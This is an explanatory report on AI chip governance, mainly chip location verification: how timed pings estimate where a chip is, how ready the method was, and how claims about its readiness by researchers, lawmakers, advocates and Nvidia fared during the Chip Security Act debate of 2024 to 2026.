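# Why AI policy researchers present chip and compute governance mechanisms as ready to deploy

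## What it means to call a chip-governance mechanism ready

Compute governance means controlling or overseeing AI chips and data centres to govern how people develop and use artificial intelligence. "Compute" is the field's word for computing power. Some of the instruments are ordinary law, such as export licences and reporting duties. Others are technical features in or around the chips, and researchers and advocates have often told lawmakers that one of these features could be put into use almost immediately. Whether such a claim is true depends on what "ready" means, which can range from a sound design on paper to a system that smugglers have tried and failed to defeat.

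### Why governments reach for the chips

Developers train the most capable AI systems on thousands of specialised processors, typically graphics processing units (GPUs) such as Nvidia's H100, linked together in large data centres. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that governments can control this hardware more easily than data and algorithms, the other technical ingredients of AI. A big cluster of chips is detectable because it fills a building and draws a great deal of power. Chips are excludable because a seller can withhold a physical object, while anyone can copy a file. Officials can also measure computing power, and a handful of companies control the supply of chips. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, name Nvidia for chip design, TSMC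 for fabrication and ASML among the makers of manufacturing equipment. They also cite an estimate that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule aimed at them need not affect many others.

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but enforcement has lagged. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that smugglers brought about 100,000 controlled GPUs into China in 2024, with a range from tens of thousands to a million depending on the assumptions. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, told AI Frontiers that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers the controls, has no reliable way to track a chip after its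 first export.

### What the mechanisms are meant to do

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature in an AI chip, or in hardware around it such as a network card or switch, that reports on, verifies or limits how or where the owner uses the chip. O'Gara and colleagues point out that sometimes the feature needs no new hardware, only a change to the firmware, the low-level software that runs a device. This matters for readiness because a firmware update can reach chips that customers already own, whereas a redesigned chip could take several years to reach production, and the stock of chips without the feature keeps growing in the meantime.

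Location verification checks roughly where a chip is, usually by timing its signed replies to servers at known places. Its main use would be to expose chips bought legally in one country and resold into another where export controls forbid them.

Chip licensing, which O'Gara and colleagues call offline licensing, would make a chip's performance depend on a licence that runs out. The chip would meter its own work, for example by counting clock cycles, and once it had used up its allowance it would shut down or run at reduced capacity until the owner loaded a new licence. The issuer would sign each licence cryptographically to prevent forgery. Each licence would also name one chip and carry a running number, so that owners couldn't share or reuse it. Intel already sells a related product, Intel On Demand, which uses licences to unlock certain functions of its processors.

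Verifying training runs is more ambitious. A developer would prove to an outsider how much compute, or which data, went into a model without handing the model over. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Ansari describes a family of protocols in which the developer regularly saves snapshots of the model during training. An inspector can then rerun a few stretches of the training to check that each snapshot leads to the next. Much of this is still only proposed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) offers a way to collect the raw evidence for such checks, but it excludes undeclared computers from its scope, and a developer could use those to hide a training run.

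### How location verification works

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, which Brass and Aarne wrote in 2024 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, recommends locating chips with a method based on delay instead of GPS. This is because GPS signals often do not penetrate a data centre, and researchers have built a device for about $200 that fakes them.

Each chip holds a secret key, stored where its owner is not supposed to be able to read it. A server at a known place, which engineers call a landmark, sends the chip a challenge over the internet. The chip signs the challenge with its key and sends it back. The landmark checks the signature, to make sure that the reply came from the right key, and notes how long the exchange took. Because no signal travels faster than light, that time puts a ceiling on the distance between the two:

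maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, or 5 milliseconds each way. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so the chip lies within about 1,000 km of the landmark. If a regulator fears that a cheat might use a radio or laser link instead of fibre, they can use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which raises the limit to 1,500 km. Either way, the chip is somewhere inside a circle around the landmark. With several landmarks, the chip must lie where the circles overlap.

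IAPS worked through an example with real network timings. A signal between a chip in Tokyo and a landmark in Osaka takes 4.665 milliseconds one way, so the chip can be at most 933 km from the landmark, which makes China an implausible location. If a Japanese buyer has resold the chip to Shanghai, the signal takes 24.24 milliseconds and the limit rises to 4,848 km. The regulator then cannot rule out China and has a reason to look further, but the timing does not prove that the chip is there.

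The result depends on the assumed signal speed. At the vacuum speed, the Tokyo chip's circle grows to about 1,400 km and includes part of north-eastern China, so an honest owner can no longer show that the chip is outside China with a measurement from Osaka alone. IAPS expected such failures to be common under this stricter speed, perhaps in more than half of cases, because internet traffic takes indirect routes. For example, a packet from Moscow to New York travelled 11,050 km to cover a distance of 7,500 km.

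An owner who wants to cheat gains little by slowing the replies down, since that only widens the circle in which the chip could be, and a regulator can treat every slow chip as suspect. Speeding the replies up is more useful, and private "dark fibre" lines do this by avoiding the detours and congestion of the public internet. They undermine any scheme that infers distance from ordinary internet delays, although they cannot exceed the cap of 200 km per millisecond. IAPS estimated that renting one strand across the roughly 100 km between Kaliningrad in Russia and Gdańsk in Poland would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month, and did not think this would deter a serious adversary.

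The timing also locates the key, which gives the chip's location only while the key remains in the chip. An owner who managed to read the key out of a chip in Shanghai could load it onto a device in Tokyo, and every later measurement would accurately locate that device instead of the chip.

### A scale for readiness

Engineers have long graded technologies by maturity, but the usual grades barely measure resistance to cheating. This report uses its own five-step scale, given below, which no agency has adopted.

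1. **Concept.** Somebody has described a design, and no known obstacle rules it out.
2. **Laboratory prototype.** Developers have made it run on real hardware under their own control.
3. **Pilot with real users.** Outside owners of chips have tried it in working data centres.
4. **Deployment at scale.** It runs on large numbers of chips as a matter of routine.
5. **Proven resistance to determined cheating.** Capable attackers with the chips in their hands have tried to defeat it, and could not do so cheaply or without leaving traces.

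For most products the fourth step would be the last, because customers want what they buy to work. But a governance mechanism may be in the hands of someone who wants it to fail. O'Gara and colleagues stress that this is unusual, since designers of chip security have mostly tried to protect the user from others, and here the user is the possible attacker. Developers could start the fifth step early by hiring people to attack a prototype before anyone installs it widely.

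The difficulty of the fifth step depends on the attacker. IAPS distinguishes between companies that would be deeply embarrassed to get caught, firms that will spend heavily to cheat in secret, and states that do not care who notices. Ansari argues that even against states a mechanism need not be tamper-proof, because a laboratory that can open and alter one chip would find it too expensive to do the same to thousands. It would be enough for tampering to leave evidence that inspectors could find later, as in nuclear inspections. The exception is a weakness planted during design or manufacture, which would be present in every chip in the production run.

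The claim that "location verification works" can mean several things, depending on the step. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that developers have demonstrated the timed exchange on H100 chips, so the claim is true of a prototype. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool it had introduced the year before to verify the identity and location of chips. By Nvidia's own count, reported in CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. If that count is right, the claim is also true of deployment at scale, at least for one maker's product.

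It is unproven on the last step. Customers who install the tool willingly and keep the chips where they belong don't test the cryptography, so 100,000 such installations are weak evidence that it would work against a smuggler. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that an adversary with physical access could extract the keys on which current methods depend. They propose recognising each GPU by its physical quirks instead, and report up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests, so their method is a laboratory prototype. Nvidia had not disclosed any penalty for providers that fail to comply when TechRadar published *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

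Lawmakers don't necessarily have to wait for the fifth step. IAPS compared an imperfect scheme to a spam filter, which people keep using even though some spam gets through. Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen took a similar but more reserved view in *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They judged that timed pings, backed by physical inspections, could go into use at a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and would produce leads for investigators. They also thought the shortcomings of such a system had received too little attention, and advised a period of testing before BIS decides whether to mandate any one method. If a mechanism is used only to decide where to inspect, it can still be useful when a fair number of attempts to cheat it succeed. The fifth step is hard to do without when a mechanism switches chips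 off automatically or two rival powers rely on it for a treaty, because even a few successful cheats could then be too many.

### Where the mechanisms stand

Sastry and colleagues stated in the abstract of their 2024 paper that ideas for compute governance varied significantly in their readiness, with some already in pilots and others still needing fundamental research.

In April 2026, Ansari, of the University of Chester, sorted 20 mechanisms into four grades, from currently deployable to speculative. Ansari rated software-based location verification as near-term, meaning it needs engineering work but no new science. Location verification with strong tamper resistance built into the hardware still required research and development, as did hardware-enforced licensing, remote off-switches and proof of training. The mechanisms already deployable were mostly administrative or coarse: cloud billing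 records, power monitoring, physical inspection and export controls. Ansari repeats an earlier estimate that metering and licensing built into the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough of the world's chips had the feature.

These grades call for caution because Ansari reviewed published work and did not test any hardware. The near-term grade for location verification leans heavily on the IAPS paper, so the two are closer to one opinion than to two. Fleet Intelligence has since taken location verification further into field use than the grade indicates. The top grade also combines functional prototypes with production systems, which the five-step scale separates. Still, the taxonomy gives the best public overview of the field, and Ansari makes a relevant criticism of the rest of the literature, that authors often describe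 all the proposals at the same level of abstraction, so readers cannot tell a tool in daily use from a sketch.

### Three ways to overstate

A claim overstates readiness if it places a mechanism on a higher step than the evidence available at the time supports. Nvidia's figures for 2026 therefore cannot justify a 2024 claim that the technology was already in wide use. Similarly, a failure next year would not mean that someone who describes today's evidence correctly had overstated the mechanism's readiness.

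The plainest way to overstate a mechanism's readiness is to say something false about it. An adviser who told a committee today that independent testers had proved location verification secure against a hostile state would be wrong, and the committee could find that out by asking to see the test.

Overstated readiness is harder to notice when the claim is true but omits its conditions. The IAPS paper's main finding was that delay-based verification in software seemed feasible and relatively cheap in the near future, at less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Its summary also lists several open questions to resolve before such a scheme would be viable, including who would run it, how the chips would store and use their keys, and whether anyone could detect the use of dark fibre. A briefing note that reported the finding without these questions would contain nothing false,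 but it would make the mechanism seem closer to ready than the summary does.

The remaining way is to make a true statement about an easier task. IAPS separates the general problem of finding a chip anywhere on earth from the narrower one of showing that it is not in a restricted country. It thought a few dozen landmarks would probably be enough for the narrower problem, while AI Frontiers cites research that good accuracy worldwide might take up to 500. Success at the narrower task is only weak evidence of success at the general one. Intel On Demand shows that a chip can check a licence, but Intel's customers are unlike a foreign military that could attack the chip in a laboratory. Software that tells AI training apart from other work has reached 95% accuracy in cooperative data centres, but Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested it against people who disguise their workloads.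 The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, has pointed to the decades for which similar technologies such as GPS have operated "in other contexts". Such comparisons show that the principle is sound, which supports the lower steps, but a listener may take them as support for the higher ones.

### The people a claim passes through

A researcher works out what a mechanism could do and writes up the result with its assumptions. A think tank, such as IAPS or CSET, employs researchers, publishes their reports and briefs officials on them. An advocacy group uses such findings to campaign for a particular law. A funder, often a philanthropic foundation, pays for much of this work and decides which projects continue. Congressional staff advise members of Congress and help draft bills such as the Chip Security Act of May 2025, which would require location verification for exported AI chips. By the time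 a finding reaches these staff, it may have been shortened to a single line, from which they have to work out which step it describes.

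## What was claimed for chip location verification, 2024 to 2026

Location verification has the most complete record of such one-line claims. Between 2024 and the end of 2026, a think tank, members of Congress, an advocacy group, trade associations and Nvidia all made claims about how close it was to being ready for use, and Nvidia then deployed a version of it. Each claim can therefore be compared with what people knew at the time and what happened next.

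### From an introduction to a plan

In 2024 Brass and Aarne described their paper for IAPS as "an initial introduction" to location verification. Their evidence was a survey of existing ways to locate a device and the worked example from Tokyo and Shanghai. This evidence puts the mechanism at the concept step. They left exactly where to place the landmarks out of scope, and they warned that moderately advanced adversaries could still manipulate the method. They suggested that chip designers experiment with it on the chips most at risk of diversion.

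The paper also described the narrower feature, which only shows that a chip is outside the restricted countries, as "probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible". This was a judgement about the feature's value, though a hurried reader could take it to mean that the feature was finished. The paper argued that even an imperfect check would put off most would-be cheats and would need little other investment.

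A later, unsigned memo on how to build the system used firmer language. It draws on Brass and Aarne's paper, cites a report from December 2024, and names no organisation behind it. The memo describes delay-based verification as a "practical, implementable solution" and says engineers could adapt existing protocols without much new development.

The memo's design is more detailed than the 2024 sketch. Operators would rent landmark servers from cloud companies and first have the landmarks ping one another. Operators know the distances between landmarks, so they can learn how delay relates to distance on the real internet. They would then draw a curve that gives a maximum distance for each delay, set so that about 95% of the measured pairs fall under it. Each landmark would then ping the chip perhaps 20 times and keep the fastest result, since congestion can only slow a signal down. The system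 would combine the distances into a probable region and flag a chip only if suspicious readings persisted for hours or days.

Calibrating on real traffic makes the circles smaller but gives up part of the physical guarantee. An owner could use dark fibre, which is faster than the ordinary routes the operators measured, to keep a chip outside its calculated circle. According to the memo, such an attack would take significant resources and specialised knowledge, and other checks might expose it. This argument is reasonable for a small smuggling ring but weaker for a state.

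Short descriptions of the memo also usually leave out that most GPUs cannot run the exchange themselves, so an ordinary processor has to handle it and pass on the messages that the GPU has signed. If the owner could copy the GPU's credentials to that processor, the landmarks would be timing the wrong machine. Accuracy in the permitted countries also still "requires empirical validation", according to the memo. The memo presented a fuller concept, although the word "implementable" suggests something closer to a product.

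### Readily available

The claim reached a wider public on 5 May 2025, in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill*. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former particle physicist who had designed computer chips, was about to introduce a bill on chip tracking. Reuters paraphrased him as saying that the technology was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. It quoted John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, as saying that "the technology to do it already exists".

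Independent technical experts interviewed by Reuters agreed with Foster. Two people with direct knowledge of Google's operations told Reuters that Google already tracked the location of AI chips across its data centres. But Reuters added that the technology was not yet widely used. Foster distinguished location tracking from his other aim, preventing unlicensed chips from starting up, which would be more complex to build. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress said that tracking would give only a rough, country-level location. He argued that this would still help BIS sort exported chips into those very likely still in place and those worth investigating.

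The components of chip location verification were more developed than the complete system. Nvidia's chips already had the keys, and Google was already checking chips at scale, but they were its own chips and it had no reason to deceive itself. A system that a seller or regulator could use on somebody else's chips was at best a prototype. Foster's phrase "readily available" was therefore a fair description of the components, but it overstated the system's readiness if listeners thought he meant the whole system.

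Foster and seven other lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House ten days later, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Researchers writing for other researchers in those same weeks sounded less certain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates ping-based tracking "High" for feasibility but gives a timeline of two to four years and calls its precision relatively low. O'Gara and colleagues listed protection against tampering by well-resourced attackers among the problems still needing investigation.

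These assessments do not directly contradict Foster. A mechanism that supports an international agreement may have to withstand attacks by states, whereas Foster wanted to catch smugglers. But someone who had heard "two to four years" would probably not have chosen the bill's deadline of 180 days after enactment.

### The demonstration and the estimates

The best evidence for the claims of 2025 was a demonstration on Nvidia's H100. Transformer reported that the developers used Google Cloud Run, a commercial hosting service, for their landmarks, the servers that time the chip's responses. This suggests that a regulator could rent servers instead of building a network. The demonstration made the mechanism a laboratory prototype, which *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes as a "rudimentary version" of the approach.

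The cost estimates are harder to interpret, because one figure seems to have changed its meaning on the way. The 2024 IAPS figure of less than $1 million covered a whole system and several years of upkeep. Transformer gave less than a million dollars as the possible cost of rolling out the firmware update alone. It then added a separate IAPS estimate for the landmarks, which was 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each. The servers alone would cost:

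100 × $25,000 = $2.5 million a year, up to 500 × $25,000 = $12.5 million a year

These numbers and the 2024 figure cannot be for the same system. They differ partly because the 2024 figure was based on a few dozen landmarks. Even so, three dozen servers at this price would cost $900,000 a year, using up the original budget in just over a year. A staff member who remembered only "under a million dollars" would have underestimated the running cost several times over.

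The error affects the accuracy of the claim more than it affects the policy. The CAIS Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, has cited an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 advanced AI chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, to China in 2024. The most expensive version of the landmark network would cost about 0.2% of that value each year. In September 2026 CSET also found that pings were the cheapest way to comply with the bill, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

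Estimates of the time needed depended on what people thought had to change. IAPS thought that a systematic rollout might take as little as six months. Sceptics replied that major changes to a chip's architecture take two to three years. James Petrie, a compute security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, said that, according to Nvidia's own documentation, the processors already contained the necessary key. If he was right, the work was in firmware and software, and the longer estimate did not apply. It would apply to another version, also called location verification, that adds new anti-tamper hardware.

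The stated accuracy also varied. IAPS's 2024 paper gave a range of about 10 km to 1,000 km for delay-based methods. The later memo cited a median error of under 100 km, and the CAIS Action Fund gave a figure of about 50 miles (80 km). The memo's figure was a median, so half of the errors were larger. It came from research on other networks, which used 80 landmarks in Europe, and the memo cited similar precision in the United States with 450. Both regions have dense, well-connected networks. The memo warned that in less developed regions, internet providers may route domestic traffic through other countries and produce misleading delays.

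Measurements on AI chips came later. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports tests on two rented Nvidia chips, an older V100 and a recent B200. Using 167 landmarks from a public measurement network, the method placed the V100 within 270 km of its declared site and rejected all 11 decoy locations. It placed the B200 within 44 km of its declared site.

Whether such errors matter depends on how close the chip is to China. Malaysia, a common stop for smuggled chips, is so far away that an error of 270 km makes no difference. The Taiwan Strait is only about 130 km wide at its narrowest, so the same error could put a chip on the wrong side. The memo had named that border as one needing especially dense coverage. The claim of "country-level accuracy" was sound for most export routes, but nobody had established it for the hardest ones.

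### Proven technology

The strongest claim came from the CAIS Action Fund, which campaigned for the bill. Its page *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* has a section headed "Location Verification Is Proven Technology", which says the ping-based method "can be deployed at scale" and is "secure and widely deployed". The page is undated, but it cites the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which was more cautious and told the government to "explore" location verification.

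The Fund wrote that prototypes worked on Nvidia chips and that Nvidia agreed it could implement the method in software. It added that advanced chips already had the necessary security features and transmitted data about their temperature and power use. These points support the view that the method can work, but they don't show that it was already in wide use on exported chips or that anyone had tried and failed to cheat it.

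The CAIS Action Fund used Nvidia's supposed agreement to support a claim about proven technology. Its companion page answering objections, *The Chip Security Act*, quoted Nvidia as saying that software-based verification was "technically feasible to develop". That phrase describes something that does not exist yet, so it is evidence only for the concept step.

"Widely deployed" may have referred to timing network signals in general, which engineers have done for decades. The statement would then be true, but about an easier task than locating AI chips held by other people. If it referred to locating those chips, it overstated readiness by two steps while the H100 prototype was the best example.

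The Fund had a better argument about delay. Trade associations wanted proof that the technology worked "at a global deployment scale" before any mandate. The Fund called this a Catch-22, in which companies oppose deployment and then cite the lack of deployment as evidence against it. The objection is fair, because a mechanism can never be deployed if it must first be proven in deployment. But a pilot with a few willing owners, or a prize for the first team to fool the landmarks, would have produced evidence without a global rollout. The Fund dismissed further study as "unnecessary delay" because Nvidia had already conceded feasibility. That concession covered only whether Nvidia could build the feature, so it would still have been useful to study whether a smuggler could defeat it.

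### Resistance to cheating

The easiest way to cheat is to disconnect the chip. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* notes that a host with physical control can cut the power, refuse to run the check or avoid the servers. Disconnecting a chip does not make it appear to be in the right place, so a regulator can treat a missing response as a warning. But some honest operators also keep their machines offline for security, and a regulator would have to visit those data centres or rely on sworn statements.

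A more ambitious cheat could use a relay, a machine near the landmark that answers for a distant chip. A simple relay fails if only the chip can produce the signature, because the challenge still has to travel to the chip and back. A relay succeeds if nothing ties the reply to that particular chip, or if the owner has copied the key. The topology paper concludes that network timing alone "remains vulnerable to relays". It proposes tying each reply to a map of tiny delays inside the chip, which the relay in its tests did not reproduce. Even with this addition, the paper recommends the method for cooperative hosts and describes its guarantees as weaker than those of the dedicated security hardware in newer chips.

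If the feature arrives as a firmware update, an owner may also try to reinstall the older version. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that H100s appear to have some protection against this, but that it is probably not secure enough, so new chips could be necessary. Needing new chips would turn a six-month software project into a hardware project of several years, at least where the owner is a capable adversary.

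Advocates answered such objections mainly by reasoning. According to the unsigned memo, a virtual private network, which sends traffic through another computer, typically only adds delay, and this rules out the simplest tricks. Advocates said the stolen key and the private line would be expensive, but nobody had measured the cost by paying a skilled team to try them. Ansari, reviewing the literature in April 2026, still described dedicated spoofing infrastructure at scale as a theoretical concern, and CSET was still recommending a period of testing that September.

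### The industry's account

While advocates were saying that the technology existed, Nvidia was telling Congress the opposite, according to former congressional staff who spoke to the news outlet Semafor. Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026) relays the report. The staff said that in 2025 Nvidia claimed it could not meet the bill's requirement to locate its chips, that tracking would take entirely new technology, and that it would be easy to spoof even then. They also said that Nvidia's lobbyists warned it would create cyber vulnerabilities. One former staff member said that a committee had spent six months correcting what Nvidia had told other offices. These are recollections by unnamed people, some of whom had opposed Nvidia on the issue.

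In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other trade groups wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. They called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process" before Congress legislated. Their request was consistent with the evidence, because the mechanism was still a prototype and its security was untested.

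In its best-known public objection, which the Taipei Times (2025) reported on 6 August, Nvidia said that "embedding backdoors and kill switches into chips would be a gift to hackers". The Chinese authorities were also questioning the company about the American proposals at the time. A timed ping requires neither a backdoor nor a kill switch, and the CAIS Action Fund quoted a clause stating that the bill must not be read as requiring a kill switch. Nvidia's objection was about security risks and did not address whether it could locate its chips.

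In December 2025 Nvidia presented Fleet Intelligence, optional software that could indicate which country a chip was in. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, which draws on Reuters, the software uses the GPU's existing security functions and estimates the country from the delay in communication with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia presented it as a service for monitoring the health and inventory of a fleet of chips, and expected to offer it first for its Blackwell generation. When Reuters asked about smuggling, Nvidia confirmed that the tool could show a chip's country but would not say whether it could prevent diversion.

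Three months later, in March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia as a member, opposed the bill's tracking mandates as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". "New" was reasonable for a legal duty that no chipmaker had ever had. "Untested" was accurate only for resistance to cheating, since the basic exchange had been tested. "Potentially infeasible" is difficult to reconcile with Nvidia's product, which worked on the same principle. The association could reply that it also spoke for companies without such a product, and that a mandate for every covered chip is more demanding than an optional service. However, the bill as drafted by November 2026 also allowed inspections and company declarations in place of pings, neither of which needs new technology.

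On 12 November 2026 MIT Technology Review published an interview in which Foster described his private conversations with Nvidia (summarised in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says*, 2026). Foster said that when he discussed technical questions with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", but that they never put anything in writing.

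This is what one sponsor of the bill remembers the other side telling him. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it. The account is believable mainly because it fits the product Nvidia had already released. It also concerns only whether Nvidia could carry out the measures, not whether a determined smuggler could undo them.

The 30 November requirement that some overseas cloud providers use Fleet Intelligence was a condition Nvidia set for its customers, not a government order. The tool would show which chips the providers had and where, for Commerce Department audits. CBS News reported that Nvidia would also visit sites after delivery. The company was preparing for its chief executive to testify in Congress that week about how its chips had reached China.

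### Which claims held up

Foster and Moolenaar were right that the technology existed, insofar as its parts existed and a company could assemble them quickly. Nvidia presented a working tool about seven months after the bill was introduced in the House, which makes IAPS's estimate of six months look reasonable for software, although Nvidia may have started work before May 2025. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated two to four years, which was too long for an ordinary commercial version but may prove right for one that can withstand attack by a state.

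If Nvidia's count of 100,000 GPUs under Fleet Intelligence is right, chip location verification was deployed at scale by November 2026. That count is smaller than the CAIS Action Fund's figure for chips smuggled to China in 2024 alone. Fleet Intelligence is also voluntary, so a shell company that planned to relabel its chips and disappear would not have opted in.

The Fund's description "widely deployed" was still wrong for the period before the tool existed. It has not yet been shown that the tool is "proven" or "secure", as the Fund called it, against a serious attempt to cheat. The Fund was most accurate when it claimed only that chipmakers could build the feature in software.

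The industry's reported statement that the requirement "couldn't be done" was the most clearly wrong of all the claims, and Nvidia itself disproved it. The claim that the requirement needed entirely new technology was also wrong, since Fleet Intelligence runs on security functions that the chips already had. Nvidia's warning about spoofing has held up better. Researchers with no stake in Nvidia's sales have described relays and stolen keys as real weaknesses, though nobody has shown that exploiting them on thousands of chips would be easy.

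The bill sets a lower bar than some of its supporters did, requiring location verification by techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs* reported on the bill's progress towards the annual defence act in December 2026. A method in commercial use is feasible on any ordinary reading. Congress could vote for the bill without believing that the technology was cheat-proof, so the stronger claims for the technology look unnecessary as well as premature.

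In 2024 IAPS left open who would run the landmarks. So far, Nvidia runs them in Fleet Intelligence. Because Nvidia also sells the chips, the evidence is only as reliable as the seller's reporting. Bloomberg has reported, according to Freedom Bunker, that Nvidia's disclosures to the government understated its sales to one customer, the Singapore company Megaspeed, by about 50,000 chips. Megaspeed is under criminal investigation over suspected smuggling and says that it complies with export law. Whatever the explanation, the gap is half as large as the tool's entire reported coverage, and accurate pings would not have closed it if the missing chips were never on the list to be pinged.

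### What the record cannot show about motive

Someone who overstates a claim may be under pressure to sound confident, may sincerely believe it, or may have judged the evidence well but worded the claim loosely. The wording alone can't always show which, as with Foster's remark. He had designed chips, outside experts agreed with him, and later events largely bore him out, so sincere and competent judgement is enough to explain what he said. He was also due to introduce a bill within days, which gave him an incentive to sound confident. The remark fits both explanations equally well, so an observer who already distrusts politicians will attribute it to the incentive.

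The difference in tone between the 2024 paper and the later memo also has several possible explanations. Brass and Aarne offered "an initial introduction", while the unsigned memo offered a "practical, implementable solution". A cynical explanation is that the memo was written to persuade officials. Another is that its writers had interviewed seven professors and drawn on further research, which can justifiably make a writer more confident. They may also have been different people from Brass and Aarne, with different views. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing who wrote the memo, and having the drafts, comments from reviewers and funders, or the recollections of people involved.

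A change of story between audiences is more informative, because the speaker's knowledge stays the same. Nvidia comes closest to this. Its representatives reportedly told staff that tracking was impossible, but told Foster that of course they could do it. If both accounts are accurate and the conversations took place at about the same time, ignorance is a poor explanation. The difference could still be innocent, since the company's engineers may have been more optimistic than its lobbyists, or may have solved the problem between meetings. Nobody has published the dates of Foster's conversations.

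Reporters also quote people who sound sure, and campaigners put their most confident line in a heading. An adviser who tells a committee "probably, for most routes, if nobody steals the key" is unlikely to be quoted in a newspaper. A collection of public claims will therefore contain more overstatement than the conversations it came from, even if no speaker yielded to pressure.

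## How short legislative windows reward claims of readiness

The congressional calendar could be one pressure behind a confident claim like Foster's. A bill that has no chance in one month may pass easily in another, and advisers who want to shape it need a proposal ready when that month comes.

### Kingdon's policy windows

The standard account of such moments is *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the American political scientist John Kingdon. Kingdon interviewed officials, congressional staff, lobbyists and researchers about health and transport policy in the late 1970s to find out why governments take up some ideas and not others. He concluded that problems, solutions and politics develop largely independently. Officials learn of problems through crises, statistics and complaints. Specialists work on solutions for years, often before anyone has a problem they want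 to solve with them. Politics changes with elections, the public mood and interest-group campaigns.

A policy window is a short period when a recognized problem, an available solution and favorable politics coincide, so that a measure can pass. Some windows are predictable, such as the yearly renewal of a law, while others follow a disaster or an election. Windows close when the news moves on, when officials change jobs, or when people feel that they have dealt with the problem. This leaves little time to develop a solution, so it has to exist before the window opens. The political scientist John Kingdon found that specialists tend to drop ideas that do not seem technically feasible, and that dropped ideas are unlikely to be available when politicians want a solution.

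An adviser can prepare for a legislative window by testing a mechanism early, or can leave it untested and say it is ready. Short windows reward overstated readiness because a legislator with a few weeks to decide may not be able to tell whether the mechanism has been tested.

Kingdon's theory is easy to fit to events afterwards, because almost any law that passed can be described as a meeting of problem, solution and politics. It also requires only that a solution be available, and a mechanism that is still a prototype can meet that requirement.

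### The bill's calendar

When members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, the Trump administration had just withdrawn a Biden-era rule on the global flow of advanced chips and had not announced a replacement. *ΗΠΑ* ("USA"), on the Greek news site Liberal.gr, adds that Donald Trump was touring the Middle East that week and announcing chip deals, despite growing opposition inside his government. Senator Tom Cotton had introduced a Senate version the week before Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, introduced the House one. A problem, a gap in policy and a published design already existed, but there was not yet enough political support.

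By the end of August Huizenga was trying to attach the measure to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill that Congress is nearly certain to pass. The draft, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025), still contains bracketed queries from its drafters. One is about which record a company would have to keep, and another has two question marks in place of a deadline. Such gaps are normal in a discussion draft, but Huizenga would have missed that year's defence bill if he had waited for a better text. The measure did not become law in 2025.

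In February 2026 Reuters reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia chips. In March prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. On 26 March the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0, according to FastDemocracy's legislative tracker (*Chip Security Act*, 2025). ZDNet Korea described the Supermicro case as the decisive trigger. That is probably too strong, because FDD Action (2026), a national security advocacy group, had already issued an alert supporting the bill on 3 March, more than two weeks before the charges made the news. The charges may have made the vote unanimous when a majority was already likely.

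The next window was again the defence bill. In mid-July, Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported a move to add three China-focused measures to it: the Chip Security Act; the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict exports of the most powerful chips; and the Match Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. Although the defence bill is must-pass legislation, the Senate failed to open debate on its version on 14 July, by 50 votes to 46, because Democrats objected to the military action against Iran and to the bill's overall cost. The House passed its version on 22 July by 219 to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Kasanmascheff, in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, reported that the House version lacked provisions comparable to the Senate's chip restrictions.

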